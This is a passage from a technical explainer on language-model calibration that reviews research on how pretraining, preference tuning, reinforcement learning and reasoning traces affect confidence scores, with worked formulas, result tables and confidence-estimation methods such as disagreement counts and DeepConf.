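*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to expect calibration over meanings. The paper groups answers by meaning, as semantic entropy does, and calls the total probability of the most likely group the model's semantic confidence. The model is calibrated in this sense if, for example, the most likely group is correct for 70% of the questions where semantic confidence is 0.7.

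If it is right only 60% of the time, the model's loss can be lowered by multiplying the probability of every text in the top class by 0.643 on each such question, then rescaling all the probabilities to sum to one. The top class falls from 0.7 to 0.6, and the wordings inside it keep their relative shares. The average loss on these questions drops by 0.023, the same as the difference between p = 0.7 and p = 0.6 above. Because this correction is so simple, a model trained for long on this loss should already have learned it.

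Nakkiran and colleagues fully prove one part of this argument. They show that a model is perfectly calibrated over meanings on a set of questions if and only if no rule can reduce its loss by reading the top class's probability and scaling that class up or down based on it. This holds for any model and any way of grouping answers. In an approximate version of the result, an average calibration error of c leaves at least 2c² of avoidable loss. An error of 0.1 leaves at least 0.02, but an error of 0.02 may leave as little as 0.0008, so removing small errors during training may reduce the loss very little.

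The equivalence alone doesn't show that real models have no such gains left, so Nakkiran and colleagues assume that pretraining finds every improvement that is easy for the network to learn. An earlier theorem by Jarosław Błasiok and colleagues supports a weaker version of this assumption, for idealised training that finds the best network of a given size.

It also has to be easy for a model to rescale a whole class of answers, which is not obvious, because the model writes one token at a time and must adjust its first token before the answer exists. Nakkiran and colleagues work out the adjustment. Each candidate token's probability is multiplied by

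1 + (f − 1) × g

and the results are rescaled to sum to one. Here f is the factor for the top class, 0.643 in the example, and g is the chance that the answer will end up in the top class if the model writes that token next. After rescaling, "Paris" (g = 1) gets 0.86 times its old probability and "Lyon" (g = 0) gets 1.33 times. "It's" leaves the city open (g = 0.7), so it keeps its probability and the correction comes later in the sentence. A network that already computes g therefore needs only a small extra circuit. This proves that such a network could represent the change, but not that training would find it.

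Together, the proofs and assumptions give the testable prediction that a pretrained-only model will be calibrated when it can predict, from the question alone, how its answers will be distributed over meanings. The model does not need to be able to identify the correct answer.

The prediction concerns only the top class, so for the damaged parcel it would apply to the 0.64 for refunding but not to the 0.21 for replacing. Calibrating every option at once would require more adjustments than training could learn. The prediction also applies only to questions that resemble the pretraining data, so Nakkiran and colleagues would not expect calibration on TruthfulQA, which collects popular misconceptions.

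### Over 650 evaluations

Nakkiran and colleagues tested the prediction on pretrained-only and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They used two sets of mathematics problems (GSM8K, at school level, and the harder OpenMathInstruct-2) and two sets of factual questions (TriviaQA and the harder SimpleQA). Each prompt began with five worked examples answered in the same style, which was a word or short phrase, a full sentence, or, for mathematics only, written-out reasoning.

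The study sampled 50 answers to each question at temperature 1 and grouped them by meaning. Confidence was the share of samples in the largest group, and the prediction counted as right if that group matched the reference answer. The study measured calibration error with a version of ECE that replaces bins with a smooth average.

Nearly all the pretrained-only models were well calibrated when they answered directly, whether in a phrase or a sentence. This included models with fewer than a billion parameters, and more accurate models did not have lower calibration error. Many instruction-tuned models were miscalibrated in the same settings, mostly because they were overconfident.

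Reasoning before answering worsened calibration on mathematics even in pretrained-only models, which became underconfident. On GSM8K, a model might reach the right answer in 30 of its 50 attempts and give various wrong answers in the other 20. Its confidence is then 0.6, but the most common answer in such cases is almost always right. This fits the prediction, because a model that has to work out an answer can't predict it beforehand.

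To check that explanation more directly, Nakkiran and colleagues trained small add-ons for five Qwen2.5 models to predict, immediately after the question, the final answer the original model would reach. Models whose answers were easy to predict were also well calibrated. However, the comparison has only 15 points, and the hard-to-predict ones are the runs with reasoning plus the smallest model answering in sentences, so it mostly repeats the contrast between reasoning and answering directly.

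The most informative comparison for post-training is between three versions of one model. Mistral-7B is only pretrained, Zephyr-7B-SFT adds supervised fine-tuning on instructions, and Zephyr-7B-DPO then adds preference tuning. The preference-tuned version was clearly miscalibrated, while the other two were better calibrated. Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning both use log-loss, but preference tuning does not, so the kind of loss seems to matter more than whether the model is trained further. However, the comparison covers only one model family at one size, and the preference-tuned version also had the most training.

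Nakkiran and colleagues also suggest why language models that have only been pretrained lack the overconfidence that Guo and colleagues found in image classifiers. Language-model developers stop training before the loss on new text rises, while classifier developers often continue because they care about the number of errors.

### Earlier evidence from lettered answers

Earlier language models were not always well calibrated. *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?* (2020) tested Google's T5 and other models on question answering and found that their probabilities matched their accuracy poorly, even where they answered well.

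The evidence that pretrained-only models are well calibrated comes largely from Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), whose Anthropic paper *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* introduced P(True). They tested models with 0.8, 3, 12 and 52 billion parameters on lettered multiple-choice questions, including MMLU and the large BIG-Bench collection. The largest models were well calibrated, even on TruthfulQA. Calibration improved with model size, unlike in the later tests with sampled answers, and improved further when the prompt contained a few solved examples.

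Accuracy and calibration also depended a good deal on the answer format. When Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option with "none of the above", both fell, because even the 52-billion-parameter model chose that option too rarely. Adding twenty solved examples to the prompt did not help. An agent's option to escalate a case or ask for more information is similar, so a developer should check the probabilities for that option separately.

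They also computed P(True) for answers taken from the original options. The largest model was well calibrated except near 0 and 1, where it was overconfident. A company would set its thresholds for automated action near those extremes.

Models were worse at judging answers they had written themselves. Without solved examples in the prompt, P(True) stayed close to 0.5 for typical answers and was poorly calibrated. Solved examples improved its calibration more than its ability to separate right answers from wrong ones.

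In another experiment, Kadavath and colleagues trained a model to predict from the question alone whether it would answer correctly. After training on trivia, its predictions had an AUROC of 0.86 on new trivia questions. The skill carried over only partly to completing passages, a task it had not trained on, where it gave low probabilities to everything and the AUROC was 0.61. Training on that task as well raised the AUROC there to 0.85.

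In one quick test, a model tuned with human feedback to be helpful and harmless looked badly miscalibrated, but dividing its logits by a temperature of 2.5 largely fixed the problem on three benchmarks.

The GPT-4 Technical Report made it widely known in 2023 that post-training can worsen calibration. It plotted the probabilities of the four answer letters against accuracy on part of MMLU, before and after post-training. The points for the pretrained model lay close to the diagonal, where probability equals accuracy, and those for the post-trained model did not. Post-training changed the probabilities a good deal even though average accuracy on multiple-choice exam questions stayed about the same.

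### Why rewards sharpen the probabilities

The coin example in the first section showed that a pure reward for being right favours a probability of 1.0. In practice, a penalty usually keeps the model close to its earlier version, called the reference model. Let q(y) be the reference model's probability for answer y, r(y) the expected reward and b the weight of the penalty. Training chooses the probabilities p(y) to maximise

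Σ p(y) r(y) − b Σ p(y) ln[p(y) / q(y)]

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two models agree and grows as they move apart. Setting the derivative for each p(y) to zero, while keeping the total at one, gives ln[p(y) / q(y)] = r(y) / b + constant, and therefore

p(y) = q(y) exp(r(y) / b) / Σ q(y′) exp(r(y′) / b), summed over every answer y′

The optimal probabilities are the reference probabilities multiplied by exp(r / b) and rescaled. Suppose refunding is right for 60% of one kind of damaged parcel and replacing is right for the other 40%, and the reference model is perfectly calibrated, with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. If a right decision earns one point, the expected rewards are also 0.6 and 0.4.

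| Penalty weight b | Odds of refund to replacement | Probability of refund |
|---|---|---|
| No reward training | 1.5 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 1.5 × e^0.2 = 1.8 | 0.65 |
| 0.2 | 1.5 × e^1 = 4.1 | 0.80 |
| 0.05 | 1.5 × e^4 = 82 | 0.99 |

With b = 0.05, the share of right decisions rises from 52% to almost 60%, because the model nearly always chooses the better option. But its confidence in a refund is 0.99, while a refund is right only 60% of the time.

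Nakkiran and colleagues use the same operation, multiplying and rescaling, to describe an easy reduction in pretraining loss. The factor that lowers the loss moves confidence towards the true frequency. When a model is trained with a reward, the factor depends on the reward and the penalty weight, and it can move confidence far from that frequency.

The formula may also explain why a single temperature could repair Kadavath and colleagues' model so well. When there are two options and a calibrated reference model gives the better one a probability of p, reward training adds (2p − 1) / b to that option's log-odds, ln[p / (1 − p)]. When p is near 0.5, this roughly multiplies the log-odds by 1 + 1 / (2b), as lowering the temperature would. With b = 1/3, the multiplier is 2.5. Dividing the new logits by 2.5 then turns the sharpened probabilities back into 0.60 where the true probability is 0.60,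 and into 0.86 where it is 0.90.

The repair works in this example because the reward depends only on whether the choice is right. Human raters also reward tone, length and agreement with their own views. Suppose they prefer the message that offers a replacement, so its expected reward is 0.2 higher even though a refund is more often right. With b = 0.05, the probability of replacing rises from 0.4 to 0.97. Changing the temperature can't undo that, because it never changes which option is most probable.

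Scoring rules can also encourage overconfidence. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite the observation that most benchmarks score "I don't know" as zero, the same as a wrong answer, so guessing can raise a model's score but not lower it. They also attribute part of the overconfidence to the chat format, since instruction-tuned models are more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer presented as a user's.

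### When calibration can be recovered

The miscalibrated Zephyr model was trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a form of preference tuning that doesn't use a separate reward model. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (Xiao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) attributes the overconfidence after such training to "preference collapse", in which the model favours the preferred response more strongly than people do.

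The formula above shows how this can happen. If 60% of raters prefer one response to another, the usual reward model gives it a reward that is higher by ln(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.405. If the two responses start out equally probable, a penalty weight of 1 would give the preferred response a probability of 0.6, while a weight of 0.05 would give it 0.9997. Xiao and colleagues propose that this concentration of probability carries over to exam questions, where the model then puts nearly all its probability on one letter, whether or not it is correct.

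They tried to reverse the damage with a short round of further training on 3,000 multiple-choice questions from three datasets, and tested the result on 2,000 others from the same sources. In one version, training applied log-loss only to the correct letter. In the other it also covered the text of the question, and a term in the loss penalised miscalibration. Here are the results for the three models tuned with DPO:

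| Model | After DPO: ECE | After DPO: accuracy | Trained on answers: ECE | Trained on answers: accuracy | Trained on questions and answers: ECE | Trained on questions and answers: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Tulu | 0.195 | 62% | 0.024 | 64% | 0.090 | 83% |
| Olmo 2-7B | 0.156 | 62% | 0.054 | 66% | 0.099 | 85% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.201 | 63% | 0.065 | 65% | 0.098 | 83% |

Training on the answers alone cut the ECE by about two thirds or more and slightly raised accuracy. Fitting a temperature instead gave an ECE of 0.067 to 0.113. The improvement from training partly carried over to ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions not included in the extra training, where the ECE fell from 0.12–0.13 to 0.02–0.07. In comparisons judged by GPT-4-class models, the models' responses did about as well overall after the extra training as before, so the models kept the benefits of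 preference tuning.

The second version was far more accurate but less well calibrated. Xiao and colleagues explain this with a threshold, the highest accuracy a model can reach with an ECE of zero. They call a model below the threshold "calibratable" because it can become perfectly calibrated without losing accuracy, and they place most preference-tuned models in this group. Above the threshold, they argue, perfect calibration is impossible and any further gain in accuracy makes calibration worse.

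If a model with 85% accuracy kept all its choices but gave each chosen option a probability of 0.85, its ECE would be zero and its accuracy would not change, so this threshold can't be a limit on probabilities in general. If a model can represent any distribution, as the theorems behind the threshold assume, no model can be above it. The trade-off in the table is better read as describing what this fine-tuning achieved. The accuracy gains were also partly specific to the three datasets, with 20 to 23 points on new questions from the same sources but only 2 to 5 on ARC-Challenge.

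Xiao and colleagues chose these models because their calibration was notably poor, so an ECE near 0.2 may not be typical of preference tuning. They left out Meta's official Llama-3.1-8B because it was decently calibrated in their tests.

### Measurements from 2026

Work from 2026 also finds that reward training raises confidence, but its results for supervised fine-tuning are more mixed. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) counted highly confident wrong answers in Tülu 3, an open model family with a published version for each training stage. Supervised fine-tuning raised their share from 0.28% to 1.16%. Answers were about three tokens long at every stage. DPO and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks each answer, then multiplied the number of confident errors by up to 13.7 across Mistral and Llama models. The entropy of the first token fell at every stage.

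The fourfold rise in confident errors is compatible with the Mistral comparison, where the supervised version stayed fairly well calibrated, because a count of confident errors does not measure calibration. A calibrated model that gives 1,000 answers with 99% confidence should get about 10 wrong, and one that gives 4,000 should get about 40 wrong. The rise could come from a model that is confident more often but still calibrated, or from one that has become overconfident. Either way, a company that acts on every answer above a threshold will take more wrong actions.

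A more direct comparison favours supervised training. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) took Qwen3-4B-Instruct, whose developers had ended its training with reinforcement learning, and trained it further on the same seven tasks in three ways: supervised fine-tuning, DPO, and GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that scores each answer relative to other answers to the same question. Only supervised fine-tuning restored good calibration. Reinforcement learning reduced the gap between confidence and accuracy, but only because accuracy rose. If a model is always 95% confident, raising its accuracy from 70% to 80% lowers its ECE from 0.25 to 0.15 without making its confidence any more informative.

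Supervised training for generated answers did not make the model overconfident, even though it used only the model's own correct solutions, which could have encouraged overconfidence. This is encouraging, but the model is small and was tested on the same tasks it trained on.

Calibration is worse when models reason before answering. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) measured an ECE above 0.3 on mathematics for every model it tested, mostly from overconfidence, and found that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards increased the ECE. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) found that, at decision tokens that follow reasoning, models trained with GRPO were again overconfident and models trained with supervision were better calibrated. The usefulness of the confidence also depends on when software reads it. In *Post-Training Shifts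 Confidence* (2026), a model trained by reinforcement learning had poor confidence before it reasoned, but after it finished, its confidence was the most useful of the models compared.

Such before-and-after comparisons need the model from each training stage, so they use open models. For commercial models, outsiders can usually measure only the final version. *Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling* (2025) tested two commercial models on MMLU and found that GPT-4o mini gave a confidence of exactly 1.0 on 45.7% of questions, and GPT-4o on 22.7%. Both models are now old, but when many answers share the same score, no threshold can separate the right ones from the wrong ones.

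### Uncertainty over long outputs

The evidence so far concerns answers that software can mark right or wrong. A long text has no single correct version, so researchers compare two averages instead. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, call a model entropy calibrated if

entropy of the model's own texts = log-loss on human texts

The left side is the average negative log-probability that the model gives to text it generates. The right side is the same average for people's responses to the same prompts. If a model averages 3.0 per token on its own text and 2.5 on human text, it is more uncertain than its performance justifies. Text tends to be incoherent when its entropy is too high and repetitive when its entropy is too low.

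Cao and colleagues had four families of pretrained-only models, with up to 72 billion parameters, continue Wikipedia articles, stories and programs, with each text limited to 1,024 tokens. The log-loss on human text stayed level or fell slightly from beginning to end, while the entropy of the models' own text kept rising, so the models became increasingly underconfident as they generated more text.

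The usual explanation is that errors accumulate. In pretraining, the model predicts each token from the real text before it. When it generates, it continues from its own tokens, and one odd token puts it in a context unlike anything it trained on. Its next prediction is then less certain, which makes another odd token more likely.

Larger models barely improve on this for ordinary prose. Cao and colleagues explain why with a simplified model in which a text derails whenever it includes a token that appeared only once in training. Word frequencies roughly follow a power law, in which the frequency of the word at rank i is proportional to 1 / i^α. With m training tokens, the chance of derailing at each step is proportional to m^(1/α − 1). For prose, α is close to 1, so the exponent is close to zero and more data hardly helps, because new rare words keep appearing. For code, α is about 1.5 and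 the exponent is about −0.33, so more data helps more.

The measurements were roughly in line with this. Calibration error fell as models grew, with an exponent of about −0.05 for the two kinds of prose and −0.3 for code. At an exponent of −0.10, cutting the error tenfold would take ten billion times as much data, compared with about a thousand times at −0.33. With only three datasets, the link to word frequencies is tentative.

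Instruction tuning and temperatures below 1 both reduce entropy, which helps explain why chat models can write long coherent texts. Both also raise the log-loss on human text, meaning that the model gives less probability to what people write. In the largest instruction-tuned models, entropy fell too far, dropping below the log-loss. So the same model family can be underconfident over long texts before post-training and overconfident after it. Using mean token entropy as a confidence score therefore requires comparing outputs of similar length and setting a new threshold whenever the model changes.

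In principle, a model can be entropy calibrated without increasing its log-loss. Cao and colleagues prove this for a procedure that lowers the probability of tokens likely to lead to very uncertain continuations. The procedure needs accurate predictions of the entropy of the remaining text, with a separate predictor for every position and every candidate token, so it requires far too much computation to use. This impracticality fits with Nakkiran and colleagues' account, in which pretraining removes only errors that are easy for a network to correct.

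## What does an answer's probability mean once the model has reasoned first?

Many models now write out their reasoning, called a trace, before they answer. Software can still read the probability of the decision token, but by then the trace has usually determined the answer. If a trace about the damaged parcel ends with "so a refund is the right choice", a good predictor of text should give "A" a probability close to 1, whether or not a refund is right.

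The model's uncertainty then lies mostly in which trace it writes. Suppose it would write a trace leading to a refund 70% of the time and one leading to a replacement 30% of the time, and always gives the matching letter a probability of 0.99. Its overall probability of answering "A", summed over traces, is

p(A | question) = Σ p(trace | question) × p(A | question, trace) = 0.7 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.01 = 0.70

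Software that reads the decision token after a single trace gets 0.99 for whichever letter that trace reached. Sampling many traces and counting their answers would recover the 0.70, but would take many times as much compute.

A score read after reasoning can be calibrated without equaling 0.70. *CALIBER* (2026), a method for training models to give confidence both before and after reasoning, treats the first score as an estimate of how likely the model is to solve the problem, and the second as an estimate of how likely its answer is to be correct, given the reasoning that led to it. A trace that checks its own arithmetic might warrant 0.95, and one that contradicts itself 0.40. But the probabilities of decision tokens seldom reflect such differences.

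*Multiple Choice Questions* (2025) found that reasoning first raised models' confidence in both right and wrong answers, but more so in wrong ones, and worsened calibration for most models. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) isolated the effect in a model that answers questions about images. The model reasoned and answered repeatedly, with its earlier answers still in the context. After one round, the probability of its answer was already close to 1, but accuracy had not improved. This can happen even if the reasoning doesn't contain the answer word for word, as long as it converges on that answer.

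Some researchers have had to change how they measure confidence because of this. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) had planned to compare token probabilities with correctness, but the reasoning often stated the answer before the model gave its final answer, which biased the probabilities. For two reasoning models, *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) asks for a one-token answer 95% of the way through the trace and reads the option probabilities there. This may avoid the most extreme values, but the model has usually committed to an answer by then.

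### Supervised training against reinforcement learning

Duygu Nur Yaldiz and colleagues studied the problem directly in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*. They trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters to answer five-option common-sense questions from CommonsenseQA and to label messages from OpenAI's moderation dataset "Safe" or "Unsafe", using 500 training examples for each task. They also tested the models on two datasets left out of training, OpenBookQA (four options) and XSTest (safe or unsafe).

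The supervised fine-tuned models answered without reasoning, and their training applied log-loss only to the decision token. The other models were trained with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares several answers to the same question. They reasoned first and received a reward of one point for a correct decision. The table averages results over the three model sizes.

| Test set | Original: accuracy | Original: ECE | Supervised: accuracy | Supervised: ECE | GRPO: accuracy | GRPO: ECE |
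|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 75% | 0.226 | 76% | 0.074 | 80% | 0.187 |
| OpenBookQA | 86% | 0.123 | 87% | 0.046 | 91% | 0.077 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 79% | 0.193 | 86% | 0.042 | 89% | 0.113 |
| XSTest | 80% | 0.189 | 83% | 0.090 | 85% | 0.153 |

Models trained with GRPO were about three percentage points more accurate on average than those trained with supervision, but less well calibrated. GRPO also lowered the ECE, but again only because accuracy rose. When a model is overconfident throughout, its accuracy plus its ECE equals its mean confidence. Across the tests, this sum was 0.97 to 0.99 for the original models and 0.98 to 1.00 after GRPO, so the models remained almost certain of their answers on average. *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs* (2026) also reports that GRPO-style training harms calibration.

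The comparison can't show how much of the difference comes from the training method, because the supervised models answered directly and the GRPO models reasoned first. Testing a supervised model that reasons, or a GRPO model that doesn't, would help separate the effect of training from that of reasoning. The reasoning traces were also short, with at most 256 tokens of output during training. Yaldiz and colleagues picked the best version of each model on the test set, which makes all the trained models look better than they are.

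They call the original Qwen3 models "base" models, a term that often means pretrained-only, but these models had already been post-trained. *Probability Is Not Enough* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists Qwen3-8B among post-trained models and compares it with a separate pretrained checkpoint. The overconfidence of the "base" models therefore doesn't contradict the evidence that pretrained-only models are usually calibrated when they answer directly. With reasoning, pretrained-only models were underconfident on mathematics, although this was measured by agreement among sampled answers rather than by the probability of one decision token.

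### Swapping in the wrong reasoning

Yaldiz and colleagues sampled 64 outputs per question from the original models and recorded the probability of each decision token to see whether reinforcement learning had any moderate confidence scores to learn from. The decision token had a probability above 0.99 in 94.6% to 99.9% of the outputs, depending on the model and dataset, whether the decision was right or wrong.

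They conclude that GRPO cannot improve calibration because it can only reinforce outputs the model already produces, and almost none of these are calibrated. But the reward would be a problem even if calibrated outputs were common, because it favours always choosing the likelier answer, as in the coin example. An appendix to the paper similarly predicts that GRPO would make even a calibrated starting model overconfident. Yaldiz and colleagues did not test this prediction.

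A second experiment tested whether the decision token merely copies the conclusion of the trace. It took questions where the model had chosen one answer with near certainty and replaced the model's reasoning with reasoning from a different question in the same dataset that led to another answer. The model switched to that other answer in 92% to 100% of cases, again with a probability extremely close to 1.

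This is strong evidence of copying, because the inserted text was about a different question and should have left the model uncertain. The test does not show what happens when a trace is relevant but compares the options without reaching an answer.

Yaldiz and colleagues' own AUROC values don't support their stronger claim that decision tokens carry no information about uncertainty. On the moderation data, the original models' confidence separated right decisions from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.67 to 0.72. Small differences in confidence, such as between 0.995 and 0.9999, are therefore still informative, although rounding to two decimals would remove most of them. GRPO reduced AUROC to 0.57 for the smallest model but raised it to 0.79 and 0.77 for the two larger ones.

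### A loss for the decision token

Since the reward doesn't teach the decision token to express doubt, Yaldiz and colleagues train that token separately. GRPO still applies to every token of the reasoning, but its effect on the decision token is set to zero. A second loss takes over there:

L = L_GRPO − λ (q₁ ln p₁ + … + q_K ln p_K)

Here p_k is the model's probability for option k, q_k is the target for that probability, and λ is the weight of the new term, which is 0.001 in the main experiments. If the model's decision is right, the target is 1 for that option and 0 for the others. If it is wrong, the target is 1/K for every option, where K is the number of options. With four options, the loss pulls the probability of a correct refund decision towards 1 and that of a wrong one towards 0.25.

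The target probability for wrong decisions is no lower than 1/K because pushing the chosen letter below that could make another letter the most probable. The model might then argue for a refund but choose a replacement, and the reward for the reasoning would depend on a letter the reasoning didn't support.

The table gives the ECE for the 1.7-, 4- and 8-billion-parameter models, in that order.

| Test set | GRPO | GRPO with the added loss | Supervised |
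|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 0.244 / 0.170 / 0.148 | 0.160 / 0.129 / 0.106 | 0.074 / 0.088 / 0.060 |
| OpenBookQA | 0.115 / 0.067 / 0.049 | 0.053 / 0.019 / 0.018 | 0.046 / 0.048 / 0.043 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 0.122 / 0.110 / 0.107 | 0.087 / 0.071 / 0.071 | 0.035 / 0.053 / 0.039 |
| XSTest | 0.202 / 0.122 / 0.135 | 0.155 / 0.089 / 0.064 | 0.119 / 0.083 / 0.068 |

The added loss lowered the ECE in all twelve comparisons with plain GRPO. Accuracy fell by at most 2.7 points and rose slightly for several models. The loss also raised AUROC in all six tests with that metric. The largest gain was for the smallest model on the moderation data, from 0.57 to 0.78.

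Supervised fine-tuning still had the lower ECE in nine of the twelve comparisons, including all six on the datasets used for training. The three exceptions were the two larger models on OpenBookQA and the largest on XSTest. On these data, the supervised model would be the better choice for a developer who values well-calibrated probabilities over a few points of accuracy.

The GRPO runs above had no penalty for moving away from the starting model. Adding one for the smallest model lowered the ECE on CommonsenseQA only from 0.244 to 0.231, so it was not a substitute for the new loss. One would expect such a small improvement when the starting model is itself overconfident.

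A correction fitted after training is a stronger alternative to the new loss. Yaldiz and colleagues tried isotonic regression, which fits a rising step function to convert confidence into observed accuracy. Applied to the plain GRPO models, it reduced the ECE on held-out moderation data to between 0.041 and 0.049, lower than with the new loss alone. It transferred unevenly to XSTest, where the ECE was 0.128, 0.110 and 0.016 for the three model sizes. Combining the correction with the new loss gave a lower ECE in five of the six tests.

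### Why the added loss still favours overconfidence

The new loss has a built-in bias. Take all the decisions that look equally reliable to the model, and let a be the share that are right. The chosen option's target is 1 for this share and 1/K for the rest, so its average target is

a + (1 − a) / K

A perfectly trained model would output the average target as its probability, because that minimizes log-loss. If 60% of such decisions are right and there are two options, this probability is 0.6 + 0.4 / 2 = 0.8. With five options it is 0.68. The model's confidence exceeds its accuracy a by (1 − a) / K, where K is the number of options. This excess is zero only when every decision is right and, for a given accuracy, is largest for binary decisions such as "safe" or "unsafe".

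Averaged over a whole test, the excess is the error rate divided by K, and the measured ECE is larger than this in all twelve tests. For the largest model on the moderation data, which got 88.5% right, the excess is 0.058 and the measured ECE was 0.071. On CommonsenseQA, the excess is 0.035 and the measured ECE was 0.106. The bias could therefore account for most of the remaining calibration error on the moderation data but only about a third on CommonsenseQA, where training probably stopped well short of the ideal. Making the weight five times larger cut the smallest model's ECE on CommonsenseQA from 0.160 to 0.043 but raised it on OpenBookQA from 0.053 to 0.096.

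If a model did reach the ideal, software could remove the bias. Solving c = a + (1 − a) / K for a gives

a = (K × c − 1) / (K − 1)

which turns a confidence c of 0.8 between two options back into 0.6. This happens to be the formula that the decision model Jev applies to its top probability. For a real model, which falls short of the ideal by an unknown amount, the result would need checking against labelled decisions.

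Ordinary log-loss with the correct option as the target has no such bias, because its ideal probability for the chosen option is a. But if there are two options and decisions of some kind are right only 40% of the time, training with that loss teaches the model to give the other option a probability of 0.6, so the more probable letter contradicts the reasoning. The uniform target avoids this contradiction but makes the model overconfident.

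### Looking for doubt in the reasoning

If the final letter mostly repeats the trace, the trace may be a better place to look for uncertainty. Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, compared six reasoning models with non-reasoning counterparts on six datasets. The confidence the reasoning models stated in words was better calibrated in 33 of the 36 model-dataset pairs, and it became more accurate as they reasoned. Yoon's team attributes this to behaviour such as trying alternatives and backtracking.

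Averaging token probabilities over the trace does not capture the same information. *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026) found that these averages stayed above 0.8 for both right and wrong answers, and that their calibration got worse at later steps. Most tokens in a trace are easy to predict even when the argument is wrong, so the next two methods focus on the unusual parts of the trace.

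### Counting the tokens on which two models disagree

Li and colleagues began with an earlier method that selects the tokens of a reasoning trace most relevant to the answer and multiplies their probabilities. When they replaced every probability with the same constant, so that the score depended only on the number of selected tokens, calibration generally improved. Much of the original score's usefulness had come from the token count, so they looked for something better to count.

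Their method, Divergent Token Confidence, counts the positions in a trace where two models strongly disagree about the next token:

1. One model writes a trace and an answer.
2. A second, usually smaller model reads the same text and computes its own probabilities for each next token.
3. At each position, software measures how far the two distributions P and Q differ, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, H((P + Q) / 2) − H(P) / 2 − H(Q) / 2, where H is entropy.
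4. The software counts the positions where the divergence exceeds a threshold.

With logarithms to base 2, the divergence is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they share no tokens. If one model gives two candidate tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and the other reverses them, the divergence is 0.53. This would count as a disagreement under the 0.50 threshold for the Qwen2.5 models, but not under the 0.60 threshold for the Qwen3 models. Li and colleagues chose one threshold per model family, using 100 training problems and the family's smallest model.

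A count of m then becomes a confidence score in one of two ways:

linear score = 0.95 − 0.09 m, with a minimum of 0.05 from m = 10 onwards

product score = (mean token probability)^(m + 4)

For a trace with three disagreements and a mean token probability of 0.93, the first formula gives 0.68 and the second gives 0.93⁷ = 0.60.

Li and colleagues tested eight models from the Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Gemma3 families on four sets of mathematics problems. These are the averages:

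| Score | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Mean token probability | 0.424 | 0.73 |
| Length-normalised product | 0.393 | 0.74 |
| Stated confidence | 0.350 | 0.74 |
| Disagreement count, linear | 0.130 | 0.75 |
| Disagreement count, product | 0.132 | 0.81 |
| Trained step-by-step grader | 0.181 | 0.90 |

The last row gives results for a separate model trained to grade each step of a solution. It ranks answers far better than the counts do, so it is a better tool, if available, for a developer who mainly wants to know which mathematical answers to check first.

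The method also works when a provider hides the probabilities, because it can use the disagreement between two outside models that read the finished text. When two small Qwen2.5 models read contest solutions by DeepSeek-V3.2, the linear score had an ECE between 0.09 and 0.13. DeepSeek's stated confidence had a much higher ECE but usually ranked answers better. Raising the stated confidence to the power m + 4 combined the linear score's better calibration with the stated confidence's better ranking. On problems from the 2025 AIME, a US mathematics contest, this lowered the ECE from 0.396 to 0.037 and left the AUROC at about 0.87.

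These calibration figures do not describe normal use, because Li and colleagues rebalanced each test set before computing ECE so that half the answers were right and half wrong. On MATH-500, one of the four sets, Gemma3-27B's mean token probability has a reported ECE of 0.445, which implies an average confidence of about 0.945 against the artificial accuracy of 0.50. The model solves 89% of the original set, so the true gap between confidence and accuracy is about 0.05. On AIME 2025, where it solves 25%, the true gap is about 0.68, larger than the reported 0.434.

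The new scores have the same problem. Suppose answers scored 0.8 are right 80% of the time on rebalanced data, or odds of 4 to 1. Restoring the true mix multiplies those odds by the ratio of right to wrong answers. A score of 0.8 would then mean a 97% chance of being right on MATH-500 and a 58% chance on AIME 2025. An operator would have to refit the score on data with the usual share of errors before using it as a probability. The AUROC values do not depend on this mix, apart from sampling noise.

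Even on rebalanced data, one fixed formula doesn't work equally well on every test. For Qwen2.5-32B, the linear score's ECE was 0.066 on MATH-500 and 0.283 on AIME 2025, where its AUROC was only 0.60. All the tests were in mathematics, so they give no direct evidence about refunds or tool calls.

Longer traces also contain more disagreements and tend to be wrong more often, so the count could partly reflect length. Li and colleagues checked this with Qwen2.5-7B on MATH-500. Accuracy fell from about 98% with no disagreements to between 24% and 29% with eleven or more. When they divided the count by trace length, accuracy still fell, but only to about 50% in the tenth of traces with the highest rate of disagreement. Disagreement is therefore informative apart from length, though length probably contributes to the raw count.

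### Discarding traces with stretches of low confidence

A model can also try a problem many times and choose the answer that most traces reach, which is called majority voting. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Think with Confidence*, use token probabilities to decide which traces should vote. Their method, DeepConf, scores each position by the average negative log-probability of the 20 most likely tokens:

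C = −(ln p₁ + … + ln p₂₀) / 20

This score rises when the model is more certain, because a sharp distribution leaves very little probability for lower-ranked tokens. With two tokens, probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.69, and probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 give 2.31. The score can rank traces, but it is not a probability and has no upper limit. For one contest, trace averages were mostly between 14 and 22.

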